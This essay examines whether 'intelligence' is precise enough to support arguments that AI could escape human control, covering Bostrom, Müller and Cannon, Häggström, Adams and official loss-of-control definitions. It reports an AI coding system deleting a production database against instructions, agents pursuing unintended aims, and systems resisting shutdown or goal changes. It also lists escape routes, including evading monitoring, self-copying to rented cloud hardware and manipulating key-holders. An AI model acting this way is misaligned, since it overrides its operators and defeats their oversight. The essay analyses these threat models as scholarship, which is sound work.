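# Can "intelligence" be defined well enough to reason about AI systems escaping human control?

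## The argument about AI escaping control, and where it uses the word "intelligence"

In writing about artificial intelligence, "loss of control" roughly means that an AI system keeps acting in ways nobody authorised and the people responsible for it cannot stop it. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the early 1950s that this could happen, and most versions of the argument depend on a prediction that machines will become more intelligent than people. Critics reply that "intelligent" is not defined precisely enough to support such a prediction, and that nobody can say how far today's systems are from one that could escape its operators' control. Specialists also disagree about the danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, record that some find even human extinction plausible.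 Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### The argument in four steps

Call the people or organisation that run an AI system, and that ought to be able to direct, correct and stop it, its operators. The argument then goes like this:

1. AI systems can come to exceed people in intelligence.
2. A more intelligent party can get its way against a less intelligent one.
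3. A system's aims may differ from those of its operators.
4. So operators may lose control of the system.

Published versions divide the argument differently. The philosophers Müller and Cannon reduced it to two premises and a conclusion. The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts their summary as a fair picture of how many researchers reason. The first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity. The first premise combines steps 1 and 2, which obscures the connection between them. The conclusion is also stronger than step 4, which goes only as far as the loss of control, because a system that operators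 no longer control could do modest damage, or none.

Step 1 uses the word "intelligence" to rank machines and people in a single order, since it predicts that machines will exceed people in intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They find it in the path that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched for a future machine, from far below the human baseline to rough parity with it, then to parity with all of humanity combined, and then to something vastly greater.

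The same ordering lets people extrapolate from present systems to future ones. A forecast of explosive growth in intelligence is a curve with time along the bottom and intelligence up the side. If intelligences do not fall into line on the vertical axis, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, then whatever is growing exponentially, it can't be intelligence. Bostrom even wrote the growth as an equation:

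dI/dt = O/R

Here I is intelligence, O is "optimization power" (roughly, the effort and skill that go into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. More effort or less resistance means faster growth. Wilks (2019), in the sceptical lecture *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, calls this decorative mathematics, because working out the level of intelligence at some date would require integrating the equation, and neither O nor R seems to be a function of time that anyone could integrate. Even as a metaphor, though, the equation treats intelligence as a quantity with a rate of change.

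Step 2 uses "intelligence" to explain power. The usual example is that humans dominate other animals because of their intelligence, not their physical strength. On this view, intelligence causes power, because a system that outthinks its operators will find a plan they didn't foresee or a flaw in the software that confines it. "Intelligence" must therefore mean more than a ranking, since a person can rank above others on many measures without having any power over them.

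Step 3, which is about aims, doesn't seem to use the word "intelligence", but the word comes up when someone objects that a very intelligent system would see what is wrong with a harmful aim and drop it. Defenders answer with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They add that a few intermediate goals serve nearly every final goal; Häggström's examples are self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. On this view, a system with innocuous aims might resist a shutdown because it cannot pursue them once it is off.

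### Turing, Good and Bostrom

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expressed this worry in 1951. In a passage that Häggström quotes, he thought it probable that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. Wilks quotes a milder passage from the same year, in which Turing says that a machine that can think "might think more intelligently than we do", and that people would feel greatly humbled by this even if they kept the machine subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. In that case, step 1 happens without step 4. Turing doesn't define "intelligently" in either passage. He tended to avoid such definitions. In 1950 he had proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test in which a machine tries to pass for a person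 in typed conversation.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel). Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. His definition does not say what makes an activity intellectual. But it needs no scale for weighing one activity against another, because a machine that is better at all of them comes out ahead under any weighting. The explosion depends on only one of these abilities, skill at designing machines.

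The current term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which applies it to a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Unlike Good's wording, this lets a machine fall short in a few domains and still qualify, so somebody has to decide which domains are "of interest" and which failures matter. Wilks cites another definition from the book, which he says Bostrom concedes is vague, on which superintelligences greatly outperform "the best current human minds" across many very general cognitive domains. This definition requires superiority in fewer domains, but over the best human minds rather than humans in general. Bostrom also names three forms the superiority could take: speed, the pooling of many minds, and quality of thought.

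Both definitions draw on a contrast between narrow and general AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, often better than any person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. They note that even the best chess program could not find its way to city hall, and that a self-driving car could not submit a valid chess move even with a board in full view of its camera. A general system does many kinds of tasks, including some that nobody built it for. General need not mean human-level, though companies often treat the two as the same. Google DeepMind, in a statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes artificial general intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Bengio and colleagues prefer the more modest term "general-purpose AI", for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts.

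### What counts as losing control

Definitions of the outcome in step 4 also vary. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". They concentrate on active cases, in which a system undermines the measures meant to contain it, and set aside passive ones, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

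The European Union sets a lower threshold for loss of control, one that does not depend on how hard control would be to regain. Its AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models in the Code, describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

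Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe a case that the two definitions classify differently. An AI coding system wiped an entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. They argue that this could already count as loss of control under the Code's wording, because the user was unable to direct the system reliably, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because regaining control was simple. They used the Report's 2025 edition, whose phrase "no clear path to regaining control" left it uncertain whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely expensive would count. The 2026 wording includes such cases. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues also quote, is broad too, and includes systems that behave contrary to their operators' instructions.

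A meaning between these suits the four-step argument best. Loss of control means that an AI system acts beyond what its operators authorised and they cannot readily stop or correct the system. Smaller breaches, such as the wiped database, count only as unauthorised actions.

Neither of the two official definitions sets a threshold of intelligence. Stix and colleagues found that some other authors do tie loss of control to systems more intelligent than humans, or to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". In the 130 works they reviewed, they found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were detailed enough for anyone to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction.

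### Ability, tendency and opportunity

A system needs the ability to escape control, some tendency to do so, and the opportunity. This is much the same division that Bengio and colleagues make between capabilities, propensity and deployment environment, and that the Code makes between capabilities, propensities and affordances.

The abilities Bengio and colleagues list include an AI system planning and acting autonomously, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring, and copying itself onto new hardware. Experts disagree about which combination of these abilities would be enough for an escape, and at what level. In February 2026, before that year's incidents of unauthorised action by AI agents, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time showed early signs of these abilities but fell well short of the level needed to escape.

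The clearest example of tendency is a small experiment they describe. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still navigate well, but it had learned to aim for a location, when its makers wanted it to aim for the coin. This illustrates step 3 of the argument. A system could also acquire a harmful tendency more directly, if somebody designed or instructed it to undermine control.

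Opportunity depends on what people connect a system to and what they allow it to do there. A system with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Stix and colleagues base their practical advice almost entirely on opportunity because they think researchers still understand too little about the role of the other two factors. For example, they recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

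Ability belongs to steps 1 and 2, and tendency to step 3. Opportunity has no step of its own, because step 2 assumes that a sufficiently able system would create its own opportunities. Stix and colleagues do warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. But how far ability can substitute for access is a factual question, and calling a system "more intelligent" doesn't answer it.

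### Three standards of rigour

People who complain that "intelligence" is not a rigorous concept can have different faults in mind. These faults are easier to see in a simpler word, "strong".

A word has *stable meaning* when it keeps one sense throughout an argument. "Strong" does not keep one sense in this argument: strong people can lift pianos; Maria has a strong character; therefore Maria can lift a piano. Each premise might be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "strong" refers to muscles in the first premise and to character in the second. A word with stable meaning can still have borderline cases, as "strong" does even when it refers only to muscles.

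*Measurability* is whether we can compare people or systems by a given property. We can measure strength up to a point. An arm-wrestling league only ranks people, but a barbell gives a weight in kilograms, so Maria can say she has added ten kilograms to her squat since the spring and plot the trend in her monthly figures. But if Maria squats more than Tom and Tom bench-presses more than Maria, somebody has to decide how to combine the two lifts before calling either of them "stronger" overall.

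A measure can also have *predictive use*, meaning that it helps people predict behaviour they have not yet observed. A removal firm that knows how much Maria can squat may be able to predict fairly well how she will manage a wardrobe on a staircase. It could predict much less about how she would do in a judo match, even if it weighed the barbell to the nearest gram.

Regulators already use versions of the last two, good measurement and predictive use. The European Commission asks for model evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", which the Code's glossary divides into internal validity (results are accurate for the test setting), reproducibility (other people can obtain consistent results) and external validity (results can serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test). Internal validity and reproducibility are conditions of good measurement, and external validity is close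 to predictive use. Stable meaning isn't on the list because it is a requirement for arguments, and the glossary deals with tests.

Some steps of the argument need a more exact measure of intelligence than others. If step 1 claims only that some machine could one day exceed people, a rough comparison may be enough, just as anyone can see that an adult is stronger than a toddler without testing how much each can lift. Good's machine, which is better than people at everything, would rank above them on any measure. To forecast when machines will pass people, or how quickly the gap is closing, a forecaster needs units, something like kilograms lifted for strength, and some reason to think the past trend will continue. Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence is one attempt to supply the units.

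Step 2 depends on predictive use. Knowing that a machine is more intelligent has to help people predict who will prevail when its aims conflict with its operators' aims, in circumstances that nobody has yet seen. Step 3 requires hardly any measurement, but it does require stable meaning. The intelligence that can go with almost any goal has to be the same intelligence that put the machine ahead in step 1 and gave it an advantage in step 2. Müller and Cannon object that it is not the same.

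## The objection that "intelligence" has no technical meaning

Müller and Cannon accept that "intelligence" means something in each step of the argument, but other critics doubt that it has any definite meaning. These critics think computer scientists use the word as everyone else does, as loose praise for minds that do well, and that such praise is no basis for predicting a catastrophe.

### Woolly definitions and "betterness"

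The best-known version of this objection is a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, gave in Zagreb in October 2016. He published the text on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), which is also the title of the Bostrom book it attacks. People still share it, and Boing Boing summarised it in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026).

Cegłowski begins with the argument from "wooly definitions". He says the meaning of "general intelligence" changes with the context. It can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language, or a knack for correct predictions. He argues that people can define it only by pointing to themselves, so nobody knows whether it is a quantity that a machine could maximise. He suggests that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and jokes that a much smarter mind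 might spend its days in despair or contemplation. Such a trade-off is possible, but it would reassure operators only if the machine had to give up something it needed to escape, such as skill at hacking rather than the ability to enjoy music.

Cegłowski also doubts that superior intelligence lets anyone predict who will win. He argues that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that a machine on a server would also have to get its way by talking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. People are also easier to influence by text than cats are, since a person may act on an argument, a wage or a threat. That seems right, but it depends on the particular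 skills and opponents involved, and knowing only that Hawking was cleverer than the cat does little to predict who would win.

The economist Robin Hanson made a more precise complaint in *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who discovers a grand theory of betterness, uses it to become healthier, richer, better organised and better at improving the theory, and after a few rounds conquers the world. The story sounds silly because "betterness" is mostly a concept about what people want, and there is little reason to expect a powerful theory of it. Hanson thinks people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful capacities, and no single one of them is its intelligence. Making it broadly smarter requires improving many of them, and there is generally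 no quick way to do that. He allows one exception for someone whose whole mind has been dulled by a drug, since taking the drug away will improve nearly everything at once.

A school's place in a league table works roughly this way. It summarises the exam results, and parents can learn something from it, but the head teacher can raise it only by improving the teaching of subjects like maths and French.

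Such a word can still explain things. A reply in the online discussion *The Futility of Intelligence* compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start as the explanation, and saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out luck or a larger army. Hanson could accept all of this, because his objection is about how to make something faster or more intelligent. A breeder who wanted a faster cheetah would still have to work on muscles and metabolism.

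His conclusion therefore depends on whether some method improves many mental abilities together, which is a question of fact. Hanson said only that very general and useful theories are rare. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from his 2016 book that gives "smarter" a usable meaning, namely better able to do a wide range of mental tasks with fixed resources. The fifteen objections that follow are about the history of AI, the structure of brains and the economics of research. For example, he says that in 60 years of AI research the high-level design of systems had made only a modest difference to performance. He aims all fifteen at a sudden explosion, in which one small team overtakes the world within days or months. If many companies improved their systems over many years, operators might lose control without anyone discovering a grand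 theory.

### Choosing a definition

Someone who finds the word "intelligence" too loose can choose a definition and see what follows. Holl (2024) does this in *The content intelligence* to dispute MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

Holl starts with Turing's typed-conversation test and the philosopher John Searle's reply to it. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, so a convincing performance does not prove understanding. Holl then turns for a definition to a 2020 paper by Suleimenov and colleagues, who arrange information in levels. The lowest level is single messages, such as binary numbers. The next is rules for working with messages, such as addition. Mathematics, which produces new rules, is above that, and science is above mathematics.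 Intelligence is higher still, and Holl defines it as an information processing system that can generate information processing systems at lower levels.

He concludes that present AI is intelligent to some extent. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which researchers trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside the network. When they flipped a piece in that representation from black to white, the model changed its moves to match.

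Holl's next argument hardly uses the definition. Holl argues that human motivation comes from the instincts for survival and reproduction. AI did not evolve and has neither instinct, so in Holl's view it has no needs and no drive to act. Even a very capable AI would do nothing unless its operators gave it a goal, and then it would be an intelligent tool.

But the argument about losing control requires only that a system have a goal from its operators. Holl sets aside the worry that a system would resist shutdown to pursue its main goal, arguing that AI will have no main goal, but a system that operators have put to work does have one. The coin-collecting agent that Bengio and colleagues describe had no survival instinct either, and it still pursued something its makers had not intended. Holl's definition also doesn't rank anything. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into another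 program, arguably meets it.

### Hardness as a replacement

Keith Adams thinks people should stop trying to define intelligence and use the concept of hardness instead. His essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* appeared in April 2026 on the site of Pebblebed, a venture capital firm. The publisher is relevant because the essay argues against halting AI research.

According to Adams, mathematics, information theory and computer science have no concept of intelligence that lets anyone prove theorems about it, calculate its limits or test whether a system has it. He suggests that attempts to define it fail because people stop calling an ability intelligence once they understand it. Compilers, for example, once counted as AI. Abbreviations such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) and ASI (artificial superintelligence) are as vague as the word "intelligence", although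 they look technical.

Adams's claim that "intelligence" has no technical meaning is too strong. Legg and Hutter's measure, which he doesn't discuss, is a mathematical definition of intelligence, and people have proved theorems about it. His position would be easier to defend if he said that no such definition has let engineers work out what a real machine cannot do, because his own candidate, computational hardness, is useful for that.

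Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem as the problem gets bigger, whatever program is used. One of Adams's examples is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With ten cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and a laptop can try them all. With twenty there are about 61 million billion, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly two years. For thirty cities it would need about 140 trillion years.

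Better methods skip most of the routes, but nobody has found one that is efficient for every possible list of cities. "Efficient" here means exactly that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. If the steps double with every added city, the method soon needs more steps than any computer can perform.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. If someone claims to have a round trip of under 1,000 kilometres, you only have to add up the distances. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check the evidence for a "yes". A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. Two examples are whether there is a round trip shorter than a given length, and whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

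An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for all of them. Researchers have found thousands of such problems and no efficient method for any. Most believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. This is the open question of whether P equals NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve efficiently.

Cryptographers put hard problems to use. With RSA, a common cipher, the recipient of a message picks two very large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but as far as anybody knows, reading the message requires the primes. Multiplying two primes takes an instant, while recovering them from a large enough product is beyond any present computer. MIRI concedes in a footnote that all the computing power in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit RSA key by brute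 force. (A large quantum computer could factor such numbers efficiently, which is why cryptographers are moving to other hard problems.)

Adams wants operators to base their barriers on the same kind of hard problem, because it will stop any attacker, however clever. For example, operators might program a server to reject every command that lacks a digital signature, and let only a person hold the signing key.

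### Where hard problems stop helping

An efficient method for NP-complete problems would break today's ciphers, as Adams says, but a proof that no such method exists would not show that any cipher is safe. NP-completeness is about the worst case, meaning that every method will probably be slow on some inputs. A cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key that people actually use, which is a stronger condition. Also, no one has shown that factoring is NP-complete.

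The travelling salesman problem shows how different the worst case can be from the cases people meet in practice. In *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) prove that one route through 85,900 points is the shortest possible. The points came from a chip-design problem at Bell Laboratories, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* lists the problem as the largest instance that anyone has solved. A program that searches for good routes, with no guarantee of finding the best, first found a route of that length. Proving that no shorter route existed was harder, and took over 136 years of processor time, spread across many machines. Roughly, the researchers relaxed the rules so that a "route" could use fractions of a road, which gave a lower limit on the length of any real route. They then tightened the rules and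 split the problem into cases until that limit met the length of the route they had.

Methods have improved since. In 2016, solving a tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States took about 231 processor-years. In 2025, a team solved a tour of 81,998 South Korean bars in about 44 processor-years, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, although the team wonders whether it was lucky with that map. The team found the best route within about a day and spent most of the rest of the three-month computation proving that it was the best.

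Somebody planning a journey can usually do without proof that their route is the shortest. No one has yet proved which tour of the world's populated places is shortest, but the University of Waterloo reports that a researcher beat the record in October 2025 by 44 metres, on a route of about 7.5 million kilometres. An AI system trying to escape human control would rarely need an improvement that small.

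Adams points out that hard problems limit people as well as machines, to show that a superintelligence would be as constrained as we are. But step 2 of the argument is about who gets their way, and a limit on both parties doesn't determine which is ahead. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can play perfect chess on boards of every size, which they haven't proved for NP-complete problems. Chess programs still beat the best human players, because they only have to play better than the human.

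Intruders also seldom need to break a cipher. They steal passwords, trick employees and exploit mistakes in software. Cegłowski, making a different point about how badly people build things, mentions that Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software, lost tens of millions of dollars when someone exploited a design flaw. MIRI lists what a program could do with only an internet connection, such as opening an email account, hiring freelancers, renting cloud hardware and copying its own code there. None of these requires solving a hard problem in Adams's sense. Similarly, a system that could not forge a signature under the signature scheme might find a bug in the software that checks signatures, or talk the key-holder into signing.

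Adams does rule out treating a superintelligent machine as able to do anything. If a cipher is sound and the key is out of reach, no amount of intelligence will decrypt the message, so an escape scenario that depends on decrypting it fails. His engineering advice is also good, as long as nobody assumes that blocking one escape route blocks them all. He says he has no exact correspondence between cryptography and AI safety to offer.

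### Whether the worry can be tested

The complaint about the word reflects a deeper complaint about evidence. Adams holds that the strongest worries about AI are at best "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures", such as nationalising the industry or banning whole branches of research. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Cegłowski made a similar point in 2016, when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of the time.

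Critics are right that the claim "some AI system will one day escape its operators" cannot be falsified, but this has little to do with how intelligence is defined. The claim has no deadline, so no number of years without an escape can refute it. An exact measure of intelligence would not help, since "some system that scores above 1,000 will one day escape" cannot be refuted either. The opposite claim, that no system will ever escape, can be falsified, but unfortunately only by an escape.

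Narrower claims are easier to test. The experiment with the moved coin tested whether a system can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong aim, and the agent could have gone to the coin, which would have counted against the claim. Cegłowski's remark therefore no longer describes the whole subject, though it still fits claims about machines far beyond any that exist. Whether measured trends can connect the narrower claims to claims about such machines is a separate question.

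Adams sets a very high bar by asking for a formal theory at least as strict as complexity theory before anyone entertains extreme measures. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that intelligence need only exist in the fuzzy way that other concepts do. Regulators approve medicines without a formal theory of health, but they do require trials that the medicines could fail. Similarly, it is reasonable to ask anyone who wants to ban a branch of research which results would persuade them to lift the ban.

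### Whether the argument survives without the word

MIRI takes the charge of woolly definitions to mean that a writer argues from A to B and from B to C while the meaning of "B" quietly changes. It agrees that a lot of low-grade futurism does this, but knows of no case in which Bostrom does. It says his terms may be vague, but a vague term is not the same as an equivocal one, which has two meanings. That distinction is sound. Maria's piano was a problem only because "strong" changed its meaning, not because the word was vague. Müller and Cannon dispute whether the argument about AI makes a switch of this kind. But Cegłowski only hinted at this charge, and MIRI's reply doesn't address his main one, because a word can keep a single vague meaning throughout and still not name a quantity that anyone can maximise.

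The reply refers readers to an earlier post, MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), for more on vague terms. That post cites the square root of minus one as a precedent. Mathematicians used it for two centuries before they understood what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results. But they could check those results by other means, whereas nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence until it is too late to be useful.

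MIRI also says that the debate changes little if one replaces the term "general intelligence" with a paraphrase. In its paraphrase, people are good at solving many kinds of problem, and the abilities they use overlap, so that more working memory, for instance, helps with almost any demanding task. Whatever enables people but not mice to build submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must be fairly general, since our ancestors did not evolve separate brain modules for marine engineering and particle physics. These general abilities help with planning and inventing technology, which in turn help to win conflicts. Machines could develop far more of these abilities, because a machine is easier to redesign and enlarge than a brain, and AI systems might take over the redesigning.

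This is a real improvement, because a critic can now ask whether better planning wins conflicts, or whether machines are as easy to redesign as MIRI thinks, without first settling what "intelligence" means. Still, "relatively general abilities" fills much of the same role as the old word. MIRI also writes of putting cognitive work into getting more capacity for cognitive work, as though there were a single such capacity, which Hanson doubted. And when it discusses the emus that outmanoeuvred the Australian army in the 1930s, MIRI restates step 2 of the argument in its original terms, saying that repeated encounters favour "the more intelligent and adaptive party".

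Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since tried a different replacement. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they describe intelligence as predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers the board towards checkmate, whatever its opponent tries. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition builds the conclusion into the premise, since an economist can understand markets without directing them. The objection is at least half right. Once "intelligence" includes skill at steering the world, step 2 is close to a truism, that whoever is better at getting their way will tend to get it. The difficulty is then all in step 1, the claim that machines will come to outdo people at steering the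 world in general, for which Stockfish's record at chess is weak evidence.

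## The objection that the argument uses the word in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through the argument about AI. Unusually for critics, they think each premise is true on a suitable reading of the word, but that no single reading makes both true. MIRI, however, knew of no case in which Bostrom changes a word's meaning partway through an argument.

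Premise 1, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, is about general intelligence, roughly what people have but more of it. Premise 2 is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Bostrom (2012) named this thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he said that by "intelligence" he meant roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". This is instrumental intelligence, skill at finding means to a given goal, whatever the goal is. Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition is of the same kind. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, compare the thesis with David Hume's view that reason is the slave of passion, meaning that reason serves goals and does not choose them.

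Müller and Cannon argue that this mismatch matters even though a generally intelligent machine will also have instrumental intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the machine's intelligence. They are right about the logic. People can eat any diet no matter how fast they run, but a fast runner who is also a vegan won't eat steak. Similarly, if general intelligence includes something beyond skill at finding means, that addition might rule out some goals.

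### Trying each meaning in both premises

Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. People can reflect on their goals, and Müller and Cannon think that even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. A machine that greatly outperformed people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. Anyone defending the orthogonality thesis must then claim that the machine could not reflect on its goals, that it could but would not, that it would reflect but never revise them, or that it would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon find none of these claims credible without substantial new arguments, because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

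Now suppose the word means instrumental intelligence throughout. Programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go far better than any human, yet they threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes how a more capable machine might become dangerous. It is instructed only to play the best chess it can, and it works out that it would play better with more computing power, a reliable supply of electricity and nobody able to turn it off. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine has widened its frame, meaning that it now reasons about things outside the game. They compare a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Only the general's kind of intelligence seems dangerous, and they see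 no reason why a machine with it could not ask whether chess matters.

Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. According to people who worry about runaway AI, such a program could work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. The same people apparently think it could not work out that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon say it seems arbitrary to allow the first set of thoughts but not the second.

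It would be arbitrary if the program could think about everything except ethics. But the example of the general doesn't quite support the objection. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. A machine could be just as flexible about how to win at Go without ever questioning the goal of winning.

### How a machine would judge a new goal

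Häggström replies by distinguishing a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps achieve the final one. An intelligent machine, he says, will revise its instrumental goals all the time. But Müller and Cannon's objection requires it to revise its final goal, which he thinks would seldom happen. He also can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental and sees no change of meaning between the premises.

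He rejects two of their four options. A superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, because by definition it can do whatever people can. It would also act on a revised goal, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, and suggests that this may depend on its design.

His main argument is about revision. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and suppose something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead. To compare the two goals it needs a standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. So it keeps that goal whenever

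E(paperclips | keep the goal) > E(paperclips | switch to ecosystems)

where E stands for the number it expects. A machine that switched would put its effort into ecosystems and make fewer paperclips, so the inequality nearly always holds. The same calculation gives the machine a reason to stop other people from changing its goal, which writers on the subject call goal integrity.

A threat can reverse the inequality. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that captures the machine and can read its code. If the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the machine and every paperclip it comes across. The machine adopts the new goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) use such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of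 the Orthogonality Thesis* to argue against a strong version of the thesis, on which nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute a weaker version, on which each such pair can occur in some environment. These cases are little help to Müller and Cannon, though, because the machine changes its goal under threat and learns nothing about ethics.

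Häggström answers the Go example by saying that "could work out" is ambiguous. It could mean that the program can consider whether killing everyone is bad, or that the program would conclude that killing everyone is bad. The first doesn't imply the second, since intelligence also helps a thinker avoid false beliefs, such as the belief that the moon is green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" is false, and a clever program will reject it. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the program may well agree and carry on regardless, because its only goal is to win at Go.

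Readers raised similar points when Müller and Cannon presented their paper online, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. Another offered AIXI-tl as a counterexample. It is a mathematically defined agent that would be superintelligent and would never change its goal, although it needs too much computation to run. Someone objected that AIXI-tl cannot reason about its goals, and Müller and Cannon agreed. But they had asked whether any intelligence could be broad enough to be dangerous and still be unable to question its goal, and AIXI-tl seems to be such an intelligence, at least in theory.

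Häggström's calculation may be a poor guide to the machines people actually build, because it requires a machine with one definite final goal. A reader in the same discussion objected that many arguments about AI risk apply only to agents of this kind. It isn't obvious that people are such agents. Another reader gave the example of someone who wants chocolate, reads about its fat content and decides that being thin matters more. The reader took this to show that people revise only their instrumental goals, but it is at least as natural to say that the person has two desires and no final goal that ranks them.

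Häggström thinks human flexibility of this sort comes from confusion about what we want, which a superintelligence would not share. But if training left a machine with similarly confused aims, it might revise them much as people do, though not necessarily for the better. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess after deciding that enjoyment matters more than winning. A reader replied that another parent might play to win, to teach the child that the world is a hard place.

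### If there are moral truths

So far Häggström has assumed that the machine can ignore any sense of "bad" unrelated to its own goal. He would be wrong if three claims that philosophers dispute were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. He calls this possibility the Moral Realism Tall Order because it requires all three.

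If all three hold, Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning fails. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. He answered that a machine that switched goals for this reason had never had paperclips as its final goal, only something like "paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". He now admits this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes machines can have fixed final goals, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption.

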